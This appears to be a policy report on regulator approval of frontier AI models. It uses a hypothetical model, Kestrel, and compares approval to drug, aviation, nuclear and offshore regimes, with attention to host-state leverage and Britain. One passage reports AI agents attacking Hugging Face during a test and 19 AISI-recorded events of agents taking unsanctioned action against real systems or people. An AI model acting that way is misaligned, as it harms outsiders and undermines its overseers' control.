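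Kestrel can examine the same photograph if someone uploads it. It can also draft a will or look for flaws in a bank's software, and the person asking may be a nurse, a child or a criminal. Reviewers can't use a low error rate on retinas to judge how it will handle the bank's software.

An approval requirement wouldn't have to cover every use, though. The safety case Buhl and colleagues sketched concerns only events with at least 1,000 deaths, and a regulator could limit itself to a few possible causes, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. That would give reviewers a much shorter list of hazards, although it may leave out hazards nobody has thought of.

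It is harder to give regulators a stable product to assess. Kestrel's developer may change its safeguards, tools or weights every few weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that modern AI systems often combine several models with other software, and that the same model does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power to answer. Kestrel could therefore become more dangerous after approval without any change to its weights. A regulator could limit its approval to a certain amount of computing per request, but customers can also fine-tune Kestrel or connect it to new tools.

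If Kestrel runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for such changes and block some of them, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

### Open-weight release

In early 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until airlines had inspected the aircraft. It could do this because it knew where the planes were. Regulators could not withdraw a published AI model in the same way, because nobody knows where every copy is.

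A reviewer deciding whether the developer may publish Kestrel's weights would therefore have to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could make from them, including with techniques not yet invented. The developer could no longer rely on monitoring or on the model's refusals, which users could train away. Its safety case would have to rest mainly on Kestrel's inability to cause serious harm, an argument that already looks weakest for the most capable models. An honest regulator might refuse nearly every open-weight release at the frontier. Many people would see that as a ban, and US federal policy has favoured open models.

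Yet approval has its clearest advantage over stop power here, because the decision before release is the only one that matters. A regulator could also allow Kestrel to run on the developer's computers for six months before anyone publishes the weights, which would make the decision easier by giving officials some evidence from real use.

An approval requirement for open weights is most useful when few developers in other countries can match the model, because otherwise a foreign developer could publish an equivalent within months.

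### Where drug approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with drugs in more detail than most people who use it. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Each part strengthens the other. A company tests more carefully when its next product depends on the result, and it has reason to keep the regulator's trust because it will soon submit another product. The same would be true of AI developers, since they depend heavily on their newest models.

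But the arrangement depends on conditions that drug companies mostly meet and AI developers often don't.

| What approval relies on | Drugs | Frontier AI | What could improve the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule with a legal definition | Fine-tuning and added software alter a model's risks | Models that are harder to modify |
| Identifiable companies | A known sponsor for each drug | Known developers, but many less visible deployers | High training costs, which keep developers few |
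| Tests for known harms | Long-studied harms, such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has imagined | Incident reports and better evaluations |
| Visible testing | Registered trials, often in hospitals | Private tests with patchy records | Duties to report tests and give access |
| Visible development | Few ways to sell an unapproved drug widely | Possible secret or foreign training | Monitoring of large data centres and cooperation abroad |

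The lack of an identifiable product also makes it harder to learn from experience. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, each report of a side effect adds to what doctors know about it. If thousands of companies run their own modified versions of the same AI model, an accident with one version may reveal little about the others.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval before release are that testing and release rules are hard to enforce and that the risks aren't well defined. Red-teaming can only test for risks that testers have imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

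Drug regulation works less well than a comparison with AI may suggest. One study looked at the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of 85 studies. If the FDA struggles to enforce promises from well-known companies about stable molecules, an AI regulator shouldn't count on monitoring after release to make up for a weak initial review.

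Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug law began in 1906 with powers over products already on the market, and the power to block a drug before its release came decades later. They think regulators could likewise learn from lighter AI rules, such as reporting duties, how to define a model and which tests are informative. Drug regulators have also learned to accept early signs in place of final outcomes, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. An AI regulator could treat performance on a laboratory task as a sign of the ability to help make a weapon, but someone would first have to show that the two are correlated.

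A weakness of this gradual approach, which its proponents acknowledge, is that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from. Drug regulators could learn from accidents over most of a century, but AI accidents may be too damaging for a regulator to learn the same way.

### Delay, incumbents and political abuse

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to the politics of approval as well as the delay it would cause in the race with China. He thinks that once companies need permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". For example, he argues that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's new models. If approval were required, developers would compete on their relations with officials as well as on the quality of their products.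 He would prefer more money for CAISI, voluntary testing and better security for the systems that attackers exploit.

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) shares the fear of political punishment and also raises regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. He doesn't develop that point, but other sources give it some support. *Certified Safe* concedes that approval could be too burdensome for small companies, which might need subsidies. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best when an industry has few firms. A concentrated industry could therefore suit a regulator, even if nobody set out to protect the largest developers.

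Londoño thinks the White House's informal reviews are in some ways worse than formal licensing. After the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, he called the supposedly voluntary arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", with no published standards or proper way to appeal. An FDA-style process would still be deeply flawed, in his view, but Congress would at least define its limits, and officials would have to give reasons that others could challenge. The danger of political abuse is therefore not only an argument against requiring approval, because a government can punish a developer without an approval law, and a well-written statute might restrain it.

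The objection about delay applies to a regulator's rules as well as its reviews. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe how long a significant new US federal rule can take. White House review of the proposal can last 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. The total is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer comments. A company that releases three models a year could release two more while officials revised a testing standard for Kestrel. Congress could exempt the regulator from parts of this procedure, and Mark and Scher think it should, but that would remove some of the checks that Londoño values.

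### Whether releasing a model is protected speech

Castro compares releasing an AI model to publishing, which Americans can do without government approval. If courts accepted this comparison, an approval requirement could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, Bernstein, an academic, wrote the encryption program Snuffle and challenged the rule that he needed a licence to share it. As Mark and Scher read the decisions, the courts accepted that source code, which people write and read, could be a form of expression. But the appeals court in his case did not extend this in 1999 to object code, the version that gives instructions to a machine. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code can do. The Supreme Court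 has never settled the question.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers discuss algorithms with each other, but nobody uses weights, which can be a list of a trillion numbers, to express an idea. A developer could reply that people use a language model mostly to produce language, so restricting the model restricts what they can say and read. Mark and Scher accept that text people create with a model is probably protected, and they advise legislators to assume that courts will give models strong protection too.

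A licence for speech is a "prior restraint", a restriction the government imposes before anyone has spoken. Mark and Scher say such a licence normally needs four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. They think an approval system could satisfy the Constitution.

They may be too optimistic about a system built on safety cases. Under the approval requirement, officials could refuse Kestrel because its developer had not shown it was safe, and the developer would have to wait even if their answer was late. Both features fit poorly with these safeguards. If a court applied the safeguards in full, Congress might have to set a deadline and make officials prove that Kestrel was dangerous, which would be much closer to default release.

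The court might not apply the safeguards in full. They are unnecessary if the rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it applies regardless of what the speaker says. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. Testing whether Kestrel can break into a computer fits that description fairly well, but testing whether it will explain how to make a virus looks more like a rule about content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Preventing biological attacks is probably compelling enough. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

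The constitutional risk gives American legislators a real reason to be cautious, but it can't explain why other countries haven't required approval. American courts haven't ruled on the question either, because no approval law for frontier models has come before them.

### Approving a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* tries to answer the practical objections with a complete procedure, which Salvador adapts mainly from how American officials certify new types of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would take the successor to Kestrel through five stages, and the company would need the agency's agreement to move from one to the next.

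1. The company discusses its plans with officials and reports how much computing it will use. If training will take more than 10^26 operations, the full process applies.
2. Before training, the company submits the model's design and data, a timetable, its safety measures, the security of its data centres, and predictions of what the model will be able to do at set points. A board of outside experts and officials checks these before it authorises training.
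3. During training, the company tests saved versions of the model against its predictions. The board can pause the work if, for example, the model matches the best in the world a third of the way through and is likely to improve much further. Meanwhile, officials write a list of requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
4. After training, the company runs the experiments and argues from the results. Officials have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, which they should preferably choose in secret. If the model fails a requirement, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it for a narrower use.
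5. On approval, the company receives a document that states how it may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It must report incidents, retest the model as new techniques appear, and tell officials when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem. Officials can inspect the company, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval.

This would meet all three conditions for a regulator-approved safety case, and it would apply to training as well as release. It would also give a general-purpose model something like a fixed use, because the approval would cover only the stated deployment. Planning the tests while the model trains should shorten the wait after training.

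The largest gap is the missing list of requirements. Aviation rules can be very specific. At one stage of take-off, for example, a twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that are just as easy to test, but doesn't propose a set, and says a sufficient list would probably be longer than the paper itself. Even with decades of established rules, officials needed 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. An AI regulator would start with almost no established rules and would have to write many more requirements.

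The proposal also assumes a slower pace of releases. Salvador wrote in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, and that no model had yet reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. At the September 2026 rate of four frontier models a month, the regulator would find it very hard to keep fully certifying each one, so it would need a much quicker procedure for updates.

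### Licensing the developer instead

A regulator could license companies instead of certifying every update. Ball and Ramakrishnan provide much of the reasoning for this, although they don't propose a licence or take a position on how strict the rules should be. They want duties to apply to large developers, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, instead of to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The amount of computing used to train a model is increasingly hard to define. It is unclear, for instance, whether it should include failed training runs or the computing that another model used to generate training data.

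Financial regulators often supervise companies rather than approve each product, because risky products change too quickly to examine one by one. Under a similar AI licence, officials would examine how Kestrel's developer tests its models, protects their weights and decides on releases. The developer could then issue routine updates without seeking new approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so the number of licences would be manageable.

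The disadvantage of licensing developers is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. If officials judged only the company's procedures, nobody would have to submit a safety case for Kestrel itself, so a developer licence alone would not meet the first condition for a regulator-approved safety case. A combined system could require separate approval for major steps, such as publishing weights or releasing a model with a dangerous new ability, and leave smaller changes to the licensed company.

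A company licence would also make Castro's worry about political abuse more serious, because withdrawing it can close the whole business, while withholding approval from Kestrel can hurt only one product. Officials might withdraw the licence of a company they dislike, or find that step too drastic to take at all. Fines and temporary limits on particular activities would give them more realistic options.

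### Whether the missing precedent held legislators back

Despite the lack of precedent, American politicians proposed licences, California's legislature regulated frontier models by their size, and China required registration for chatbots. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required AI companies to obtain licences, with conditions including testing before deployment. *Certified Safe* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, telling the Senate that year that "we need a licensing regime".

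There is better evidence that the distinction between regulating models and regulating their uses influenced decisions. When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But the bill did not require a regulator's approval before release, so he was objecting to regulating models by their size, whatever form the rules took.

The lack of precedent therefore looks mainly like an argument that opponents use, and it is fairly weak because every kind of approval was new once. Congress, for example, first gave drug officials a chance to object before sale in 1938. The practical difficulties behind the argument are more serious. Products change, their users are unknown, and released weights can't be retrieved. Legislators therefore have good reason to choose duties that apply to a whole company, as California and New York partly did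 with their revenue thresholds and published safety frameworks. These difficulties make copying drug approval a poor choice for frontier AI, but they don't explain why no legislature has required approval even for a company's most dangerous releases.

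## The view that only states that host frontier developers could require approval

Most countries have no frontier developer. Britain can't send inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco, and Brazil can't order a data centre in Texas to shut down. The lack of an approval requirement may therefore be due to geography, since very few governments could fully enforce one.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers governments in this position, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and the European Union. Each has to govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". As of July 2026, ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. Outside EU law and South Korea's AI Basic Act, almost nothing applied to a developer before it released a model. Most rules applied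 to the companies and public bodies that use AI, which these governments could already regulate.

### Two kinds of leverage

A host state has legal authority over a developer's offices, staff and main computing operations. With the right law, it can order the company to stop training Kestrel, stop using it internally or cancel its release. If managers ignore the order, the state can send police to the company's offices.

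A state that doesn't host the developer can only set conditions on access to its market. It can ban the company from selling its model, Kestrel, to residents and fine it for selling anyway. But a company willing to leave the country can refuse to pay even an enormous fine, and the state can then take at most roughly what the company owns and earns there.

A sales ban is enough to prevent some harms. Oliver Ritchie, who co-writes *From Turing to Tomorrow*, argues for a British regulator in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. His example is a chatbot that a child can too easily draw into sexual conversations. Britain could keep that model out whatever Americans thought of it. But keeping Kestrel out of Britain would not protect anyone there from a virus that a criminal had designed with it in another country.

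A ban is weakest when the danger arises before the company sells anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company can test a model without selling it. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AISI has recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Someone could also steal Kestrel's weights during training, or the developer could use the model for its own research for months.

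A state that hosts no frontier developers could try to influence training by refusing to admit any model trained without its approval. That might work for Kestrel if the company wanted to sell it there. It would not affect a model the company kept for itself, unless the state was prepared to ban the company's other products too.

### The developer's inequality

Let *P* be the extra profit the company expects from selling Kestrel in a country once it has approval. *C* is the cost of complying with that country's requirement, and *D* is the profit the company loses elsewhere because of the delay. The company submits to the requirement if

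*P* > *C* + *D*

*P* is usually much smaller than the company's whole profit in the country, because the company can keep selling its older models there.

Suppose compliance costs $30 million, the review takes 30 days, and the company loses $5 million for each day it holds Kestrel back in the rest of the world. Holding it back there for the whole review would cost the company $150 million.

| | Small market | Large market |
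|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from Kestrel (*P*) | $100 million | $600 million |
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net gain if only the local launch waits (*D* = 0) | $70 million | $570 million |
| Net gain if every launch waits (*D* = $150 million) | −$80 million | $420 million |

The company submits to both states if it can launch on time everywhere else. If the review delays the launch everywhere, the small state loses Kestrel unless it finishes within 14 days, while the large state could take almost 114 days without losing it.

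A review before training delays the launch in every country, because the company trains Kestrel once for the whole world. A review before release delays launches elsewhere only if the company wants to launch everywhere at once, or if it has to change the model and doesn't want to maintain two versions. A small state could therefore probably insist on approving local releases, but not on approving training.

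In practice, officials don't know these numbers, and the company has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. A company might also refuse a cheap review in one country because it fears that 20 other countries would copy it.

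### Products that Europe got late or not at all

Developers have already faced similar choices under other rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 per cent of the releases came later than in the United States or not at all, and in Britain 7 per cent did. GovAI tentatively names regulation, mostly data protection law, as the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

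Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late that year, while the model ranked highest on a widely used index of AI capabilities. European software developers could use the model through its API from the first day.

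Apple has twice delayed AI features in Europe and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to rivals (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). In 2026 Apple asked for an exemption of at least 18 months for its new assistant, Siri AI, and the European Commission refused. Apple said that giving other companies' assistants the same access would endanger users' private data. The Commission replied that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. When the assistant came out in September, it was available on iPhones in Britain but not in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

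Europe accounts for nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales, so a large market doesn't guarantee that a company will comply. But Apple can still sell iPhones in the EU without Siri AI, so it risked only the extra profit from the new assistant, which is the *P* in the inequality.

These cases support the view only in part, because companies released most models in the EU on time. Italy is a counterexample. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with more privacy information and an age check. A medium-sized country had got a foreign developer to change its product, although the changes were easy to make and didn't require a new model.

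None of these European rules required a regulator to approve a safety case. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain.

The American export control directive of June 2026 affected Europeans much more abruptly. Anthropic withdrew Mythos as well as Fable, which it had released to the public only three days earlier, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains. The host state could therefore affect customers around the world by giving an order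 to just one company.

### Who hosts developers, chips and data centres

The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China hosts companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*

Britain is a partial host. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British officials could inspect its offices and give orders to its staff there, but its American owner could move work abroad. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues don't count them as frontier developers because published estimates put their training runs below 10^26 operations. France would become a host state by this measure if Mistral trained a model large and good enough to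 reach the frontier.

Other countries have leverage over the supply of AI chips. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Belfield points out that many steps in this supply chain depend on one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls. He suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight of their training runs. Governments could also refuse to export chips to countries without an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI.

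In theory, Taiwan or the Netherlands could use this leverage to demand that the United States require approval. But withholding new chips would not stop Kestrel's developer from using the ones it already has, so the threat would mostly affect later models. The United States could also retaliate strongly, because Taiwan relies on its military support and ASML's machines contain American parts.

A state with a large data centre can act faster, because it can order the operator to stop a training run. The developer may then be able to move the work if it has spare chips elsewhere. The state also depends on American companies for its chips and customers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted conditions from Washington in return for access to American AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*

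### Large markets and joint action

Critics of this view reply that a large market can influence what companies do elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected companies to offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU as well. The EU market is too big for most companies to abandon, and maintaining two versions of a product can cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

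Whether this works for approval depends on what the company has to change. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules spread less easily than data protection rules did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European officials the full documentation. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will find it cheaper to adopt them worldwide. If European officials made Kestrel's developer remove a dangerous capability, Americans might also get the safer model. But they could get the original without waiting for European approval, so the improvement could spread without the approval requirement.

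Several states could also act together. Suppose five countries with small markets like the one in the table share a single review and all refuse Kestrel if its developer trains it without their approval. The developer would submit to the review because its extra profit from the five countries, $500 million, exceeds the $180 million cost of compliance and delay. Two of the countries would be enough, since the extra profit from them would be $200 million, but neither could succeed alone.

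Ritchie thinks that Britain's interests are close to those of the EU, Canada, Australia and India, and that acting first would strengthen Britain's position in later negotiations. But members of a coalition would need to agree on which models to review. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10^26. A coalition would also have little control over models that companies never sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict AI development itself, therefore starts with the United States and China and lets other states with special leverage join the governing council later.

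### What the view leaves unexplained

If hosting were the main obstacle, non-host states would mostly regulate how people use AI, and Schwab and colleagues found that they do. The EU's relatively strong rules also fit this view, since it has the largest market of the 20.

But non-host states have not used all their leverage. By the inequality, even a small market could require approval before local release if the company remained free to launch elsewhere. Governments may still fear that companies would skip their markets. Ritchie and colleagues warn that Britain's market is small enough that developers could leave if Britain imposed requirements they don't already meet, and suggest that fear of losing American investment may have delayed British legislation. Even so, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would require evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports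 from developers. None had become law by July 2026, but their drafters evidently thought a non-host state could try.

The larger problem with this view is that host states haven't required approval either. California is home to several of the leading developers, and its legislature could have written an approval requirement into S.B. 1047. California's power is less secure than a national government's, because Congress could preempt its law and many of the companies' data centres are in other states. This gives California a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the federal government hasn't required approval.

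A host state has the most power over a developer but also the most to lose by using it. It gets much of the tax revenue, the jobs and any military advantage, while people in every country share the risk of a disaster. Lobbying and rivalry with China are therefore likely to have the most influence in the countries best able to enforce an approval requirement. A host can become more willing to act when a model threatens its own security. According to the newsletter AI Central, the White House considered mandatory evaluation before release only after Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed national security officials.

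## Is a safety case tradition with an expert institute enough? Britain

AISI is the best equipped of the public testing bodies, so Britain's lack of an approval requirement counts against the capacity explanation. Britain is also a good place to test whether unfamiliarity with safety cases holds legislators back. For decades, British nuclear and offshore operators have needed a regulator's agreement to their safety cases, and AISI's researchers have published work on safety cases for AI since 2024. Yet as of 4 December 2026, Britain still had no statute on frontier AI.

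### How British regulators approve a safety case

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland. Parliament passed a licensing law for nuclear sites two years later. Under the current version, a company may not build or run a nuclear power station without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence names one company and one site and carries 36 standard conditions. One requires the company to have proper arrangements for writing and checking safety cases. Others let ONR pick stages, such as the first loading of fuel, that the company can't pass without further consent.

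ONR can therefore withhold its agreement long after a station has opened. In 2018 EDF found more cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at its Hunterston B station in Scotland than the safety case allowed for. The reactor had been running since 1976. EDF had to argue that it could still shut down safely, and ONR did not have to prove that the cracks would cause an accident. The reactor stood idle until August 2020, when ONR let it run for about six more months.

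The offshore regime also followed a disaster. On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and switched the pump on. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. At the time, inspectors mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, and they worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. In 1990 Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case, arguing that its installation was safe, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over inspections. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The new regulations followed in 1992, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every existing installation.

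Today the operator of a new production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before it starts operating, and it can't start until the regulator accepts the case. Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied that the operator's approach could control the major risks if the operator follows it. The regulator doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible if something goes wrong.

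British regulators also assess designs without giving permission to build. A reactor designer can ask ONR to examine a design before anyone has chosen a site. ONR spent five years on a Chinese design, the HPR1000, and confirmed in 2022 that it was acceptable, but anyone building one would still have needed a site licence.

| Procedure | Who submits | What the authority decides | Whether the company may proceed without a yes |
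|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site licence | The company that will run the site | Whether the company may use the site, and later whether it may begin certain stages | No |
| Offshore acceptance | The operator of the platform or rig | Whether the safety case shows that the operator can control major risks | No |
| Reactor design assessment | The designer, voluntarily | Whether the design is suitable for Britain | Yes, a company can apply for a site licence without this assessment, but it can't build without the licence |
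| AISI testing | The AI developer, voluntarily | Nothing; AISI reports what it finds | Yes |

If AISI tested Kestrel, it would be doing something like the reactor design assessment, with no licensing stage afterwards.

### What the older industries had

Nuclear stations and oil platforms are physical sites that an inspector can visit, and nobody can copy a reactor overnight and send it to another country. Britain can also enforce its rules against the operators, because they have staff, equipment and a great deal of money there. An oil company that left Britain over its rules would lose the oil field, whereas Kestrel's developer could skip the British market and keep nearly all its business.

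A safety case regime depends less on a fixed site than it seems to, though. Mobile drilling rigs move between countries, often under foreign owners, and they still need an accepted safety case before they work in British waters. Britain has no say over what the same rig does off Brazil. It would be in roughly the same position if it required approval only for Kestrel's release to British customers.

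The known hazard is harder to replace. Engineers knew before 1988 that escaping gas explodes, and they could calculate the size of the blast from a given leak and the wall thickness needed to withstand it. The inquiry could trace the first explosion to a single plate on a pump. Kestrel's developer has neither an agreed list of hazards nor a way to calculate how likely each one is.

The offshore timetable wouldn't suit frontier AI either. At September 2026's rate of four new frontier models a month, a six-month review would leave 24 models waiting at any time.

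These differences are good reasons not to copy the offshore regulations word for word, but they don't explain why Britain has adopted no lighter requirement, such as a legal duty to let AISI test a model before release.

### From Bletchley to the missing bill

At the end of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments would be able to test new models from eight leading companies before release. He said that until then only the companies had tested the safety of their models. InfoCom noted at the time that access was voluntary. The institute that became AISI was to do the testing for Britain.

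MPs soon doubted that this was enough. In May 2024 a Commons committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the committee also worried the institute might struggle to get models before release because it could not compel anyone to hand them over.

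Labour won the election that July with a majority of more than 170 seats. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, this became a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Neither text mentioned approval by a regulator, and a law that only required companies to publish their safety frameworks would have kept both promises.

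No bill followed. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The same month the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In October a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year. According to the committee's transcript, the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

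Critics of the delay wanted different things. In December 2025 an MP called the lack of a bill "profoundly disappointing" and asked for independent oversight and a stronger legal remit for AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). A month later, a speaker in the House of Lords objected that the delay was bad for business because companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

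A new session of Parliament began in 2026, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September still listed no frontier AI bill.

### The government's reasons

Ministers mostly say that rules should apply where people use AI. In April 2026 someone asked the government about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This resembles the argument that approval suits only products with a fixed use. But "the vast majority" leaves room for exceptions, and Labour had promised rules only for a handful of companies. Narayan's answer is therefore a reasonable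 defence of having no general AI law, but it doesn't explain what happened to the frontier bill.

Regulating at the point of use also depends on regulators that are short of money and powers. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes a February 2026 hearing at which the equality, data protection and communications regulators gave evidence. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. They preferred better coordination and more money to a single AI regulator.

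A second reason is that AISI already has access to the models. When an MP asked in May 2026 about the voluntary approach, the minister replied that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. That is an achievement for a body with no legal powers. Ritchie doubts that this cooperation will last. Companies currently get free testing from experts, but if AISI warns a company of a new danger and the company releases the model anyway, someone harmed by it could use the warning as evidence of negligence. Companies therefore have more reason to avoid asking for tests as their models become more dangerous.

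The government also wants businesses and public services to adopt AI quickly. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that adoption and safety had to go together, because people would not use AI they didn't trust. The committee concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had concentrated on growth, but gave it credit for reducing some national security risks.

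### What critics would do instead

The mildest of the critics' proposals comes from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow safety bill that would make AISI independent of the government without making it a regulator.

Ritchie would go further and create a regulator to enforce the testing that companies accepted voluntarily at Seoul in 2024. He wants it to be separate from AISI because companies may stop sharing their worries with AISI's researchers if the regulator can use what they say. AISI already keeps confidential information from the competition and communications regulators, so he thinks it could keep such information from the new regulator too. But if AISI can't pass on what it learns in confidence, the new regulator would need its own experts and would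 have to recruit them from the same small group, a problem he doesn't dwell on.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a system much closer to nuclear licensing. Under the plan in its briefing, a regulator would issue three tiers of licence for models above certain computing thresholds, and only developers that met its safety requirements could proceed. The group has also published a draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that would ban the development of AI far more capable than people. A private member's bill with that title reached Parliament in 2026, but such bills lack the government's backing and seldom become law.

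### The human rights committee's proposal

Regulator approval also had supporters in Parliament. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses and several parties, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), reports its finding that British law mostly applies once someone deploys an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Developers can also write contracts that exclude their liability, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

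Under the committee's plan, nobody could provide or deploy an AI system that posed a high risk to human rights without prior approval. The regulator would test such systems and could block a launch or order a product off the market. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to AISI, which would have a basis in law for the first time. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes these proposals.

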